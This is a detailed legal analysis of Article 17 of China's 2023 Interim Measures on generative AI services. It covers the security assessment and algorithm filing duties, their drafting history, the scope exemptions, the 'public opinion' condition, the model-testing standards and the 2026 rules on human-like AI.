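# The legal basis of China's generative AI filing regime: Article 17 of the Interim Measures

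## The Interim Measures and how Article 17 was drafted

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are China's first binding rules specifically for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. Seven central government bodies issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. Most of their 24 articles set standards of conduct for providers on matters such as training data, unlawful output, users' personal information and complaints. A provider is any organization or individual that uses the technology to offer generative AI services, including through a programming interface. Article 17, the legal basis of the filing regime, requires some providers to assess the security of their service and file their algorithms with the state.

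### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 is a single sentence. In the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), it applies to anyone providing generative AI services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity" (the Article 17 condition). Roughly, these are services through which people could form or spread opinions, or organize. Their providers must carry out a security assessment in accordance with "relevant state provisions". They must also file their algorithms, and change or cancel the filing where necessary, under a separate set of rules on recommendation algorithms.

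The Interim Measures do not define the condition that triggers the assessment, specify what the assessment must cover, or set out a filing procedure. To know what Article 17 requires in practice, one has to read it with two older instruments.

| Instrument | Issued by | In force since | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | Seven central bodies | 15 August 2023 | The two duties, and the rule that they apply only to services meeting the condition |
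| 2018 Assessment Provisions | The national internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security | 30 November 2018 | The wording of the condition, and an assessment procedure for internet services that meet it |
| 2022 Algorithm Provisions | The national internet regulator and three other agencies | 1 March 2022 | The procedure for filing an algorithm and for changing or cancelling the filing |

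Under Article 17, the 2022 Algorithm Provisions govern the filing, while "relevant state provisions" govern the assessment. The article does not name the 2018 Assessment Provisions. The link to them rests on the article's condition, which takes its wording from their title.

### Where the Interim Measures rank

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out a formal hierarchy of legislation. Laws, which the national legislature or its Standing Committee passes, rank below only the constitution. Below them are administrative regulations, which the State Council (the central government's cabinet) makes and the Premier signs. Departmental rules rank lower still, and are made by ministries and other central agencies and signed by the head of the agency.

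The Interim Measures are a departmental rule. The internet regulator approved them at an internal meeting on 23 May 2023, and six other bodies agreed to them. The heads of all seven bodies, but not the Premier, signed the order issuing them, which is dated 10 July. Some English commentary mislabels the measures. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China*, for example, describes them as an "administrative regulation", a term Chinese law reserves for regulations made by the State Council.

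As a departmental rule, the Interim Measures are limited in the duties they can impose. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department may not add to the obligations of citizens or organizations, or expand its own powers, without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. The two duties in Article 17 are such obligations, so they need that basis. Article 1 of the Interim Measures cites as its general basis four statutes (on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress) along with other laws and administrative regulations, but it does not match particular duties to particular statutory provisions. A reader therefore cannot tell from the Interim Measures alone which legal provision is supposed to authorize the security assessment.

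The two older instruments do not fill that gap. Neither comes from the legislature or the State Council, so neither outranks the Interim Measures. The State Council can modify or annul any departmental rule it finds inappropriate, and it decides which provision applies when departmental rules conflict.

### The issuing bodies and the internet regulator

The Legislation Law gives departments two options when a subject falls within the authority of several of them: they can ask the State Council for an administrative regulation, or they can make a rule jointly. Here they did the second. The seven issuers were:

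- the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator
- the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Education
- the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency
- the National Radio and Television Administration

The CAC led the work. It released the draft, and a CAC meeting approved the final text, which was issued as an order. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) describes the CAC as "one body with two nameplates," both a state institution and a Communist Party body directly under the Central Committee. The same arrangement exists at the local level. The CAC's Party status gives it more political weight than an ordinary ministry.

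That double identity raises a small technical question about whether the CAC has the power to make rules. The Legislation Law grants this power to ministries and commissions, to agencies directly under the State Council with administrative functions, and to bodies "prescribed by law". The legislature added the last group in March 2023, four months before the Interim Measures appeared. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives as an example the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity. The Legislation Law does not name the CAC in any group. The question probably has no practical effect on the Interim Measures, since five of the CAC's six co-issuers are ministries or commissions and plainly have the power.

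Article 16 assigns supervision to eight kinds of department, covering the fields of the seven issuers plus press and publication. The April draft had mostly referred to the CAC, alone or with unnamed "relevant" departments. Sun and Zeng conclude in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the CAC plays a less prominent role in the final version. That is a fair description of the text as a whole, but it is less persuasive for Article 17 because algorithm filing still runs through the CAC's system.

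### From draft Article 6 to final Article 17

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The draft had 21 articles, and its Article 6 became Article 17 of the final Measures. The table below compares the two provisions. It follows the Chinese wording in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai, 2023), a side-by-side comparison from the law firm Zhong Lun, and the English translation of the draft in *Translation* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023).

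| Point | Draft Article 6 | Final Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Everyone using generative AI products to serve the public | Providers of services that meet the condition |
| When | Before serving the public | No time given |
| What the provider does about the assessment | Applies for it, or submits it, to the national CAC (*shenbao*) | Carries it out (*kaizhan*), with no recipient named |
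| Rules for the assessment | The 2018 Assessment Provisions, by name | "Relevant state provisions" |
| Rules for the filing | The 2022 Algorithm Provisions | The same, in identical words |

The largest change is in coverage. The draft required every public-facing provider to follow the 2018 Assessment Provisions, although the title of those provisions confines them to services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity. In June 2023, before the final text was public, *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, by the legal researchers Sun and Zeng (2023), interpreted the draft as automatically placing generative AI services in that class. It also reported that seven Chinese scholars wanted to delete the provision and require an assessment only from services that actually had those characteristics. The final text requires an assessment only from such services, as the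 scholars wanted. A provider can now argue that its service falls outside Article 17 altogether, which draft Article 6 did not allow. The condition also limits the filing duty, although the wording on filing did not change.

The change of verb also matters. The draft used *shenbao*, which means to declare something to an authority or to apply to it, so the provider would have had to go to the national CAC. Under the final text, the provider carries out the assessment, and Article 17 does not mention any application or approval. The "relevant state provisions" may still require a report to the authorities. Article 19 also imposes confidentiality on the "relevant bodies and personnel" who take part in security assessments of generative AI services, which suggests that the drafters expected people from outside the provider to be involved.

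The final text of Article 17 omits the draft's "before", so the article alone does not require assessment or filing before launch. Any such requirement has to come from the rules it refers to, or from how officials apply them.

The looser reference to "relevant state provisions", however, gives providers somewhat less certainty than the draft, which named the rules they had to follow. The 2018 Assessment Provisions are the obvious candidate, given the shared wording, but the phrase is broad enough to include other rules, even ones that did not exist in July 2023. Regulators can therefore change what the assessment involves without amending Article 17.

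English-language summaries do not always reflect these edits. The Library of Congress' *China*, a legal news note of July 2023, describes final Article 17 as requiring providers to "apply to the CAC" for a security assessment, which is the draft's wording. White & Case place the assessment and filing "before launching" the service, though the article they cite no longer contains the word "before". Such summaries may describe practice correctly, but they misstate the text. The translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which has "shall carry out", is the safer guide to the wording.

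### Scope, fines and graded supervision

Two changes elsewhere in the text affect how far Article 17 reaches and what happens to a provider that ignores it.

The first change is in Article 2, on scope. The draft applied to the research, development and use of generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China, with no exemption. The final version applies to the use of the technology to provide such services, and a new paragraph exempts organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The size of this change depends on how one reads the draft. Huang and colleagues translated draft Article 2 as covering both research, development and use, and, separately, services to the public, which would include a laboratory with no public product. Sun and Zeng thought this translation misleading. They read the Chinese as making service to the public an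 additional requirement, so that the draft covered research only when it led to a public service. If they are right, the exemption mostly made explicit a limit that was already there, while the deletion of "research and development" took the development stage of public products out of the opening clause. The final text still regulates some of that stage, since Articles 7 and 8 govern providers' training data and data labelling.

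The second change concerns penalties. Under draft Article 20, where no law or administrative regulation provided a penalty, the authorities could issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct. If the provider refused to comply, or the case was serious, they were to suspend or terminate the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Final Article 21 keeps the warnings, criticism, correction orders and suspension but omits termination and the fine. Providers can still be fined under other laws, because Article 21 directs the authorities first to the penalties in the four laws named in Article 1.

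Other edits lowered the standard for providers. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", while the final text requires providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable. The final text also dropped a duty to collect users' real identities and a three-month deadline for retraining a model after it produced prohibited content. But it added a requirement that providers report unlawful content to the authorities when they discover it.

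The final version also added a principle in Article 3 that the state gives equal weight to development and security. Supervision of generative AI is to be "tolerant and prudent" as well as classified and graded, so its strictness should vary with the kind of service and the risk. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the 'Interim Administrative Provisions'*, explain this as tiered regulation that takes account of how mature the technology is and the setting in which people use the service. Article 16 requires the competent departments to write the corresponding rules or guidelines. The Interim Measures contain no scale of risk. The Article 17 condition is the nearest thing to one, because it separates services subject to assessment and filing from services subject only to the general duties, but it has just two levels and its wording is five years older than the principle.

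### Why the text changed

The two texts show that the duties in Article 17 became narrower in coverage and looser in wording, but they do not show why. An official question-and-answer note, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问* (in the Fushun government's copy), gives general reasons for the Interim Measures: the spread of false information, threats to personal data, the need to implement existing laws, and the leadership's wish to develop general-purpose AI while guarding against risks. It also repeats the principle of graded supervision, but it does not explain why the assessment no longer applies to every provider.

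Commentators have mostly credited the public consultation with the changes to the draft. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, wrote in *平衡与发展* that the final text drew widely on public comments and showed more tolerance towards an immature technology. Sun and Zeng compare the two versions and say that several changes "appear attributable" to industry and legal experts, and they list Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the companies involved. For Article 17, the best evidence of influence is the seven scholars' proposal, which the final condition closely resembles. The CAC approved the text on 23 May, only thirteen days after the consultation ended. The proposal could have influenced the text if it reached the CAC before then, but Sun and Zeng, writing a month after the approval, do not date the proposal. The CAC could also have reached the same answer by noticing that draft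 Article 6 did not fit the title of the provisions it cited.

Sun and Zeng also say that the assessment and filing duties offset the lighter penalties. This is hard to accept, because the draft already imposed both duties on more providers. In the English version of the Han Kun commentary, Duan, Cai and Jin conjecture that the European Union's draft AI legislation may have inspired graded supervision.

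## Services to the public, and the exemption for research and internal use

Article 17 applies only to services covered by the Interim Measures. Under Article 2, the Interim Measures cover the use of generative AI technology to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. Article 22 defines the technology broadly, as models and related techniques that can generate such content, but having the technology creates no duties under the Interim Measures unless it is used to provide a service to the public.

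The words "other content" keep the list open. The April 2023 draft also named code, but the final version does not, as the law firm Han Kun's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023) shows. The omission is weak evidence that code is excluded, because the application form for generative AI service filing includes code generation among the functions a provider can tick, according to *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), an unofficial guide for companies by a team of practitioners.

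Article 2 also gives priority to any other state rules on using these services for news and publishing, film and television production, and artistic creation. This does not take a newspaper's public chatbot out of the Interim Measures altogether. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by the Han Kun lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou, therefore goes too far in listing these activities among those to which the Interim Measures do not apply. In 2023, 段 and colleagues at the same firm read the paragraph more cautiously, as a link to the existing rules of each field.

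### What the exemption removes

The third paragraph of Article 2 exempts bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. It names industry associations, enterprises, education and research institutions, public cultural institutions and relevant professional institutions, and the list ends with "etc."

The type of body matters less than whether it serves the public. The list does not mention government departments or private individuals, but the "etc." leaves room for them. The first paragraph covers only services to the public, so a department whose officials use a chatbot among themselves would be outside the Interim Measures even without an exemption. Xie and Zhao (2023), also of Han Kun, similarly observe in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that the article defines its scope once positively and once negatively. A university that opens its model to everyone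 therefore cannot claim the exemption by virtue of being a research institution.

For most companies, the exemption matters because it covers the use of models. Few companies train models, but many want to use one for drafting, translation or programming, and the exemption lets them do so internally without becoming providers.

The exemption applies to the Interim Measures as a whole, so an organisation that stays within it has no duties under Article 17 or under the articles on training data, data labelling, prohibited output, complaints or inspections. Other laws still apply, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. For example, a hospital that trains an internal model on patient records still needs a lawful basis for using them.

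A laboratory that releases its model to the public loses the exemption and becomes a provider, and Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources. The Interim Measures do not state whether this duty applies to training done before the release. In practice the laboratory will have to account for that training anyway, because the filing form described in the practitioners' guide covers the sources and size of the training data. A company that expects to launch a model publicly therefore has good reason to keep training records from the start.

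### Who counts as "the public"

Article 22 defines generative AI technology, providers and users, but not "the public". The official question-and-answer note on the Interim Measures only repeats the wording of Article 2. Neither text sets a number of users above which a group becomes the public. Without a definition, lawyers and practitioners ask whether the service reaches "unspecified" people, meaning people the provider has not selected in advance.

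The table shows how the text, official guidance and this working test apply to eight cases. A "yes" means only that the Interim Measures apply. Article 17 applies only if the service also meets that article's condition.

| Case | Do the Interim Measures apply? | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory training an unreleased model | No | Text of Article 2 |
| A bank's tool for its own staff | No | Text of Article 2 |
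| The same model answering the bank's customers | Very probably | Lawyers' opinion, with some support from official filings |
| A model sold to firms through a programming interface | Depends on how the firms use it | Partly the text of Article 22, otherwise lawyers' opinion |
| A closed trial that grows large | Probably, at some point | Lawyers' and practitioners' opinion |
| A wrapper around another firm's model | Yes, if it serves the mainland public | Text of Articles 2 and 22, and official guidance |
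| A service only for users abroad | No | Text of Article 2 |
| Published model weights with no hosted service | Probably not | Inference from the text |

The laboratory and the staff tool are the easy cases, since developing a model and using one internally are exactly what the exemption describes.

The bank might argue that its customers are not the public either, because they are a closed group of account holders. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because almost anyone can open an account. Xie and Zhao give customer service as an example of a business product that probably serves the public. According to the practitioners' guide, Tesla's customer-service bot and assistants from Volvo and Mercedes-Benz were the first products of foreign companies to complete generative AI service filing. These filings show that the authorities treat customer service as a proper subject for the regime,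 although they do not prove that the companies had to file.

Sales of a model to other firms are harder to classify. Article 22's definition of a provider covers programming interfaces, so a company is not exempt just because another company runs the user interface. Article 22 also counts organizations as users, which suggests that the drafters had business customers in mind. But a "generative AI service" is by definition a service to the public, and the text leaves unclear whether a few corporate clients count as the public. Xie and Zhao would look at what the clients do with the model. If they use it to serve unspecified members of the public, the supplier is probably serving the public too. By the same reasoning, a supplier whose only client is a bank that uses the model in a staff tool probably is not. The case is less clear for a supplier that lets any company sign up, because it has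 not selected its customers, even if each of them uses the model only internally.

The two unofficial sources use different criteria for trials. Xie and Zhao stress size. They say a trial is not automatically outside the Interim Measures, especially once the number of testers reaches a certain scale, but they do not give a figure. The practitioners' guide stresses openness. It calls it a common mistake for companies to believe that a trial is not a service to the public, because the rules do not exempt testing by unspecified members of the public. The two criteria can give different answers for a very large invitation-only trial. Openness is closer to the ordinary meaning of "public", but a company that invites tens of thousands of people will struggle to show that it selected them in any meaningful way.

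A wrapper is a product that passes its users' requests to another company's model. Its maker can be a provider without owning or training a model, since Article 22 requires only that it use the technology to provide the service. Official guidance is also clearest for wrappers. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide on the Guangzhou city government's website, describes registration for services that directly call a filed model, face the mainland public and meet the Article 17 condition. A wrapper therefore goes through a lighter procedure than the model it calls, but is still within the regime.

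A Chinese company that serves only users abroad is outside the Interim Measures, because Article 2 covers only services to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. The Measures do not specify how thoroughly such a company must keep mainland users out, but one that knowingly let them in could hardly deny providing them with a service.

Neither Article 2 nor Article 22 mentions published weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model that a developer releases for download. On a literal reading, the developer has given the public a technology, not a service that generates content, and the provider is whoever then runs the model for mainland users. This is probably the better reading, but AGORA's translation of Article 22 includes services provided through programming interfaces "and other means", and a regulator could try to treat a download as one of those means.

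### Services from outside mainland China

Article 20 deals with generative AI services from outside mainland China. If one of them does not comply with laws, administrative regulations or the Interim Measures, the national CAC is to notify the relevant bodies, which then take "technical measures and other necessary measures". 段 and colleagues expect this to mean blocking access to the website or app. Article 20 makes sense only if the Interim Measures apply to foreign services, and Xie and Zhao conclude that they do when those services reach the mainland public.

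The Chinese wording of Article 20 refers to services provided from abroad "to within the territory", without repeating the word "public". It could therefore be read to cover a foreign model that a mainland company uses only internally. 段 and colleagues read Article 20 together with Article 2 and lean towards limiting it to services for the public. Article 2 supports this reading because it defines "generative AI services" as services provided to the public.

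A mainland company that puts a foreign model into its own public product is itself a provider, so the authorities can reach it directly. In the view of 段 and colleagues, it risks penalties under Article 21. In the first half of 2024, the internet regulator in Chongqing summoned a small studio that had launched a ChatGPT-based service without a security assessment and ordered it to shut the service down immediately, according to the law firm 观韬's *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*.

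App stores had begun to remove such products before the Interim Measures took effect. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the necessary licences and referred them to the 2022 rules on deep synthesis, which cover AI-generated and AI-altered media. The removals therefore show that wrappers around foreign models faced obstacles besides Article 20, but they are not evidence of how anyone read that article.

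It can also be difficult to tell whether a service is foreign. Li (2025), a Han Kun lawyer, writes in *企业使用者视角下：生成式 AI 从“能用”到“可控”的合规落地路径* that Chinese rules have no very clear standard for determining an AI tool's origin, and that opaque commercial arrangements often prevent a simple answer. She advises companies to consider a tool's commercial arrangements, technical architecture and delivery together. The owner's nationality is not enough to decide whether a service is foreign, since Article 20 concerns services supplied from abroad. Foreign companies such as Tesla have completed filings for products they offer within China.

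### On-device services

The CAC's 2026 notices on smartphones also bear on whether the Interim Measures can cover a service whose model runs on the user's own device. On 15 July the CAC published filing information for seven "on-device" generative AI services for phones, including Apple's. The notice, which the Beijing internet regulator's account 网信北京 reposted as *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), describes the filings as done under the Interim Measures. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) names the other companies as Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia, and reports that the CAC had never before cleared models specifically for smartphones.

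A notice of 23 September added three phone services, including "YOYO Claw", according to 第一财经's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). In November, Apple's service also went through the process for tablets and computers, AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026) reported. English-language reports often call these services "approved" or "registered", but the Chinese notices for phones use the term for filing (*bei'an*), not the one for the local registration of wrappers (*dengji*).

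The notices call the phone makers' products "generative AI services", the term Article 2 defines, and place them under the Interim Measures. This leaves little room for a phone maker to argue that it sells a device with a model on it, and that whatever the owner later generates is not a service the maker provides.

The notices do not settle the matter for every model that runs locally, because they give no legal reasoning and at least some of the products may also rely on servers. The Standard's *Apple Intelligence AI service registered with China's cyberspace regulator* (2026) cites an unnamed source who expected Apple's service to incorporate capabilities from Baidu's and Alibaba's models. A model that never connects to a network would be a clearer test.

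The phone filings also weaken one argument about published weights, that there can be no service without a hosted model. The two cases can probably still be distinguished, because a phone maker gives consumers a finished product that generates content for them, while a developer who publishes weights gives them something they must first set up and run.

Apple's experience before its filing suggests that even a brief or unintended launch can cause trouble. In March 2026 its AI features briefly appeared on iPhones in mainland China. The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* reports that You Yunting, a lawyer in Shanghai, thought this exposed the company to administrative penalties. This is one lawyer's view and not a ruling, but it fits Article 2, which sets no minimum duration for a service.

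### Room for research, and systems outside the regime

The case for the exemption is that it lets people build and test AI systems more freely. 段 and colleagues wrote that it greatly reduces the compliance burden during model development and eases the worries of companies that want to use generative AI for internal efficiency. A laboratory can train a model, find that it produces prohibited content and discard it without breaking the Interim Measures. A manufacturer can test an assistant on its engineers without first considering whether the tool could influence public opinion. The exemption also fits the official question-and-answer note, which describes generative AI services as the object of regulation, and the Interim Measures elsewhere encourage work on algorithms, chips and other basic technology.

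The drawback of the exemption in Article 2 is that it applies no matter how capable a system is, how many internal users it has, or how much harm it could do. Xie, Ren and Zhou confirm that systems used only for research or internally were still outside the Interim Measures as of April 2026. A company could therefore run a powerful model internally for years without an Article 17 assessment. The model could still harm outsiders if an employee misused it, someone stole it, or the company acted on its mistakes.

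Newer rules on ethics review fill part of this gap. According to Xie, Ren and Zhou, trial measures in force since March 2026 apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that carry out AI research and development or similar activities in China. Ethics committees within these institutions conduct the first review and report each year to a national platform. Outside experts must also review three kinds of high-risk work:

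- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's emotions or health
- models able to steer public consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings

Projects that have already completed a filing or registration that included an ethics review can skip the expert review.

These rules apply to laboratories that the Interim Measures do not cover, but they are a limited substitute for an Article 17 assessment. The institution conducts the first review itself, and a powerful model that a company uses only for its own programming work does not clearly fall into any of the three high-risk groups.

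## "Public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity" and the security assessment

Article 17 applies to services that are open to the mainland public and have "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". The 2022 Algorithm Provisions and the 2022 rules on deep synthesis use the same phrase but, like the Interim Measures, do not define it. Lawyers therefore turn to the 2018 Assessment Provisions.

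### What the phrase covers

Article 2 of the 2018 Assessment Provisions, which Creemers (2018) translated in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China*, lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app), along with similar services and functions. It also covers any other internet information service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilize the public to take part in specific activities. One such function is enough, so a photo editor that adds a discussion forum falls within the list.

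The definition is four years older than ChatGPT, so applying it to generative AI takes some interpretation. A general chatbot is not clearly covered by the list's entry for chat rooms, because its users talk to a model rather than to each other. The catch-all fits better, because a model that answers questions about politics, health or money for millions of people can influence what they do. The test is whether the service has that capacity, even if no one has used it. The argument is stronger if users can publish or share their conversations, since the service then also gives them a channel for their own opinions.

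An image generator inside a mini-app is an easier case, because the list names mini-apps. The wording is not limited to platforms that host mini-apps, though the generator's provider could argue that the list is aimed at them. The result is a little odd, because the same generator on its own website would be covered only if it came under the catch-all.

On the text alone, Article 17 does not cover a public web page that turns a written description into a spreadsheet formula and has no accounts, comments or sharing. Such a tool is not on the list and gives users no channel for opinions, and it is hard to see how it could mobilize anyone. The general duties in the Interim Measures still apply to it.

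Lawyers advise companies to take more caution. Xie and Zhao wrote in August 2023 that experience so far favoured a broad reading. In their view, a service may meet the condition if its direct or indirect audience is fairly open and consists of unspecified users, or if it has interactive functions such as comments, messages or posting. 王 and 杨, in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, go further, suggesting that any information service for the public may qualify. Either reading could cover the formula tool.

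This broad reading means the condition excludes almost nothing. If every service for the public meets it, Article 17 covers the same providers as the April 2023 draft did, and the words added to the final version have no effect. The text makes more sense if the condition requires something beyond public access, such as a way for users to reach each other, or answers on matters of public debate.

However, the lawyers' view is probably the safer prediction of how officials will behave. Neither pair gives an example of a public AI service that officials agreed fell outside the condition. 王 and 杨 also base their advice partly on the risk of penalties, and they report that app stores including Huawei's, Oppo's and Xiaomi's require an algorithm filing from any app with generative AI. These stores could therefore refuse an app even if its provider is right that the service falls outside the condition.

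### The 2018 assessment, step by step

Article 3 of the 2018 Assessment Provisions lists five occasions for an assessment, and Article 7 sets the deadline for the report.

| Occasion | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|
| The service goes online, or an existing service adds a relevant function | Before launch |
| New technology greatly changes the service and, with it, its public opinion properties or mobilization capacity | Before the new technology goes online |
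| The number of users grows markedly, with the same effect | Within 30 working days |
| Unlawful or harmful information spreads, showing that existing safeguards are inadequate | Within 30 working days |
| The CAC's offices or the police, at city level or above, require an assessment in writing | Within 30 working days |

If the "relevant state provisions" in Article 17 include the 2018 rules, new services therefore have a pre-launch deadline that Article 17 itself does not set.

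The provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire a third party. The assessment has to consider whether the service is lawful, whether the required safeguards work, and how well the provider controls security risks. Article 5 then lists eight items, which fall into four groups:

- **Staff:** security managers and content reviewers suited to the service.
- **Users and records:** identity checks and registration data, and logs of accounts, usage times, network addresses and devices, with records of what users post.
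- **Content:** controls on unlawful information in account names, profiles, posts, comments and groups, technical measures to protect personal data and to stop harmful information or mobilization from getting out of control, and a complaints system.
- **Help for the authorities:** arrangements for giving technical and data support to the CAC's offices, and to the police and national security bodies.

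The provider must fix any weaknesses it finds. Its report then describes the service and its licences, the safeguards and their results, and the conclusions of the assessment. The provider submits the report through a national online platform to the local CAC office and the police.

Officials first review the report on paper. They can order a new assessment if the report is deficient or the method was clearly unsuitable, and they can ask for an explanation if something is unclear. They inspect the provider on site where they think it necessary, in principle jointly. For services with major risks to national security, social order or the public interest, authorities at provincial level or above bring in experts. The 2018 rules set no deadline for the review and do not require the provider to wait for approval. In his foreword, Creemers describes the rules as increasing self-inspection without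 adding substantive restrictions on content.

### Items that fit a model poorly

This checklist suits platforms that carry users' posts. On a forum, the harmful content comes from users, so it makes sense to check their identities, nicknames and reposts. A chatbot's harmful content comes largely from the provider's own model. If the service has no nicknames, comments or groups, there is nothing to check, and "losing control over social mobilization" means little where users cannot contact each other. The identity item also fits poorly because the final Interim Measures dropped the draft's duty to collect users' real identities. The items on staff, complaints, personal data and help for the authorities are easier to apply to chatbots.

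A bigger problem is that none of the eight items on the list deals with training data, data labelling or how often a model produces prohibited content. A provider could work through all eight without prompting its model.

### Other rules and other agencies

Xie and Zhao also read "relevant state provisions" as possibly reaching beyond the 2018 text, so other rules could fill these gaps. Some of those rules already existed by July 2023. The deep synthesis rules, for example, require an assessment of tools that generate or edit faces and voices, or special objects and scenes that may affect national security or the national image.

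Three agencies also had their own assessments, which Xie and Zhao say were easy to confuse. The table shows the assessments as Xie and Zhao described them in August 2023.

| Agency | Basis | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Provisions of 2017 on new technology in internet news, followed by the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI | Under the 2017 provisions, a news provider assesses itself and then has ten working days to ask the national or provincial CAC to organize an assessment |
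| Police | The 2018 Assessment Provisions, issued jointly with the CAC | The report goes through the police's online platform, and the police are the main contact in practice |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A 2016 guide and later telecommunications industry standards | Telecommunications businesses assess new internet technologies and services |

A provider that has sent its 2018 report to the police platform may therefore not have met the CAC's expectations. At that time there were no detailed rules for assessing generative AI, but the assessments were already demanding. They covered the company's organization, staffing, internal policies, data security and operations, with separate checks on account management, content review and individual functions. It was unclear whether the agencies would combine their procedures.

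### Tests for models

In February 2024, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued more detailed requirements. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), usually called TC260-003, required providers to assess their service against each of its provisions when they filed, and to submit the assessment report. For each provision, the provider had to record whether the service conformed, did not conform or was not subject to it, and give supporting material or reasons. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part all had to sign the report.

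The current reference is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求*, in force since 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. According to its introduction, the standard is mainly for services that meet the Article 17 condition and is meant to support filing and testing. Some of its figures are in the body and others are in an annex on assessment methods.

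| What the provider checks | Figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | Unusable if more than 5% of the sampled content is unlawful or harmful | Body |
| The model's output | At least 90% of samples free of 31 listed risks | Body |
| Filtered training data | At least 96% pass a manual check of 4,000 or more items of each type | Annex |
| The question bank for testing output | At least 2,000 questions | Annex |
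| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused | Annex |
| Questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused | Annex |

Eight of the 31 risks concern violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. The rest are commercial wrongs, violations of personal rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

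The 90% figure applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, and the questions come from a bank built around the 31 risks. A model that just passes would therefore give ordinary users a bad answer less than one time in ten.

A provider cannot pass both refusal tests by having its model refuse every political question, because the bank of questions that the model should answer covers China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, among other subjects.

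The standard also covers models that run on a user's device, which makes it relevant to the phone services filed in 2026. The provider must activate the service through an official channel at first use and install a security module on the device. The module checks output with a keyword library or similar tools, keeps security logs, and updates its keywords and settings when the device is online.

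Formally, none of this is binding law. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, while mandatory standards are marked "GB" alone. The annex is only "informative", meaning it offers reference methods. This makes the 2025 standard less strict than TC260-003, which set the pass and refusal rates as requirements in its main text, though it only recommended the sizes of the question banks. The 2025 standard also has no counterpart to the three signatures, or to the older rule that a provider building on another company's foundation model must use one that has been through filing.

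The standard is voluntary but can still become hard to avoid in two ways. Officials can use it to judge filings, as envisaged in its introduction. Article 5 of the 2018 Assessment Provisions also has providers assess the safeguards set out in laws, regulations, departmental rules "and standards", without limiting this to mandatory standards. An official could therefore treat a report that omits the model tests as deficient. A provider could reasonably argue that a general reference to standards does not make a voluntary one binding, but a company that needs to complete its filing has little to gain from arguing this.

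### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

The CAC and four other bodies took a different approach in their measures on human-like interactive AI, issued in April 2026 and in force since 15 July. The measures apply to services, such as AI companions, that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants if these involve no such interaction.

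The duty to assess these services does not depend on public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity. In the final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, Article 22 requires an assessment and a report to the provincial CAC office in any of these cases:

- the provider launches a human-like service or adds a related function
- new technology brings a major change to the service
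- the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- there are security risks that may affect national security or the public interest
- the national CAC and other departments specify a further case

The user thresholds appeared in the CAC's draft of December 2025 and remain in the final text. Launching a service requires an assessment whatever its size, and the thresholds also require one when a service becomes large. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists launch as a separate trigger, but its closing advice to start preparing reports is addressed to providers that meet the thresholds. That advice does not mean that a small provider can wait until it reaches a threshold.

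Han Kun (2026) describes the triggers as clear, and they are clearer than those in the 2018 rules. The 2018 rules require a new assessment when user growth is "marked" and greatly changes the service's public opinion properties or mobilization capacity, so the provider has to judge both points, whereas under the 2026 measures it only has to count its users.

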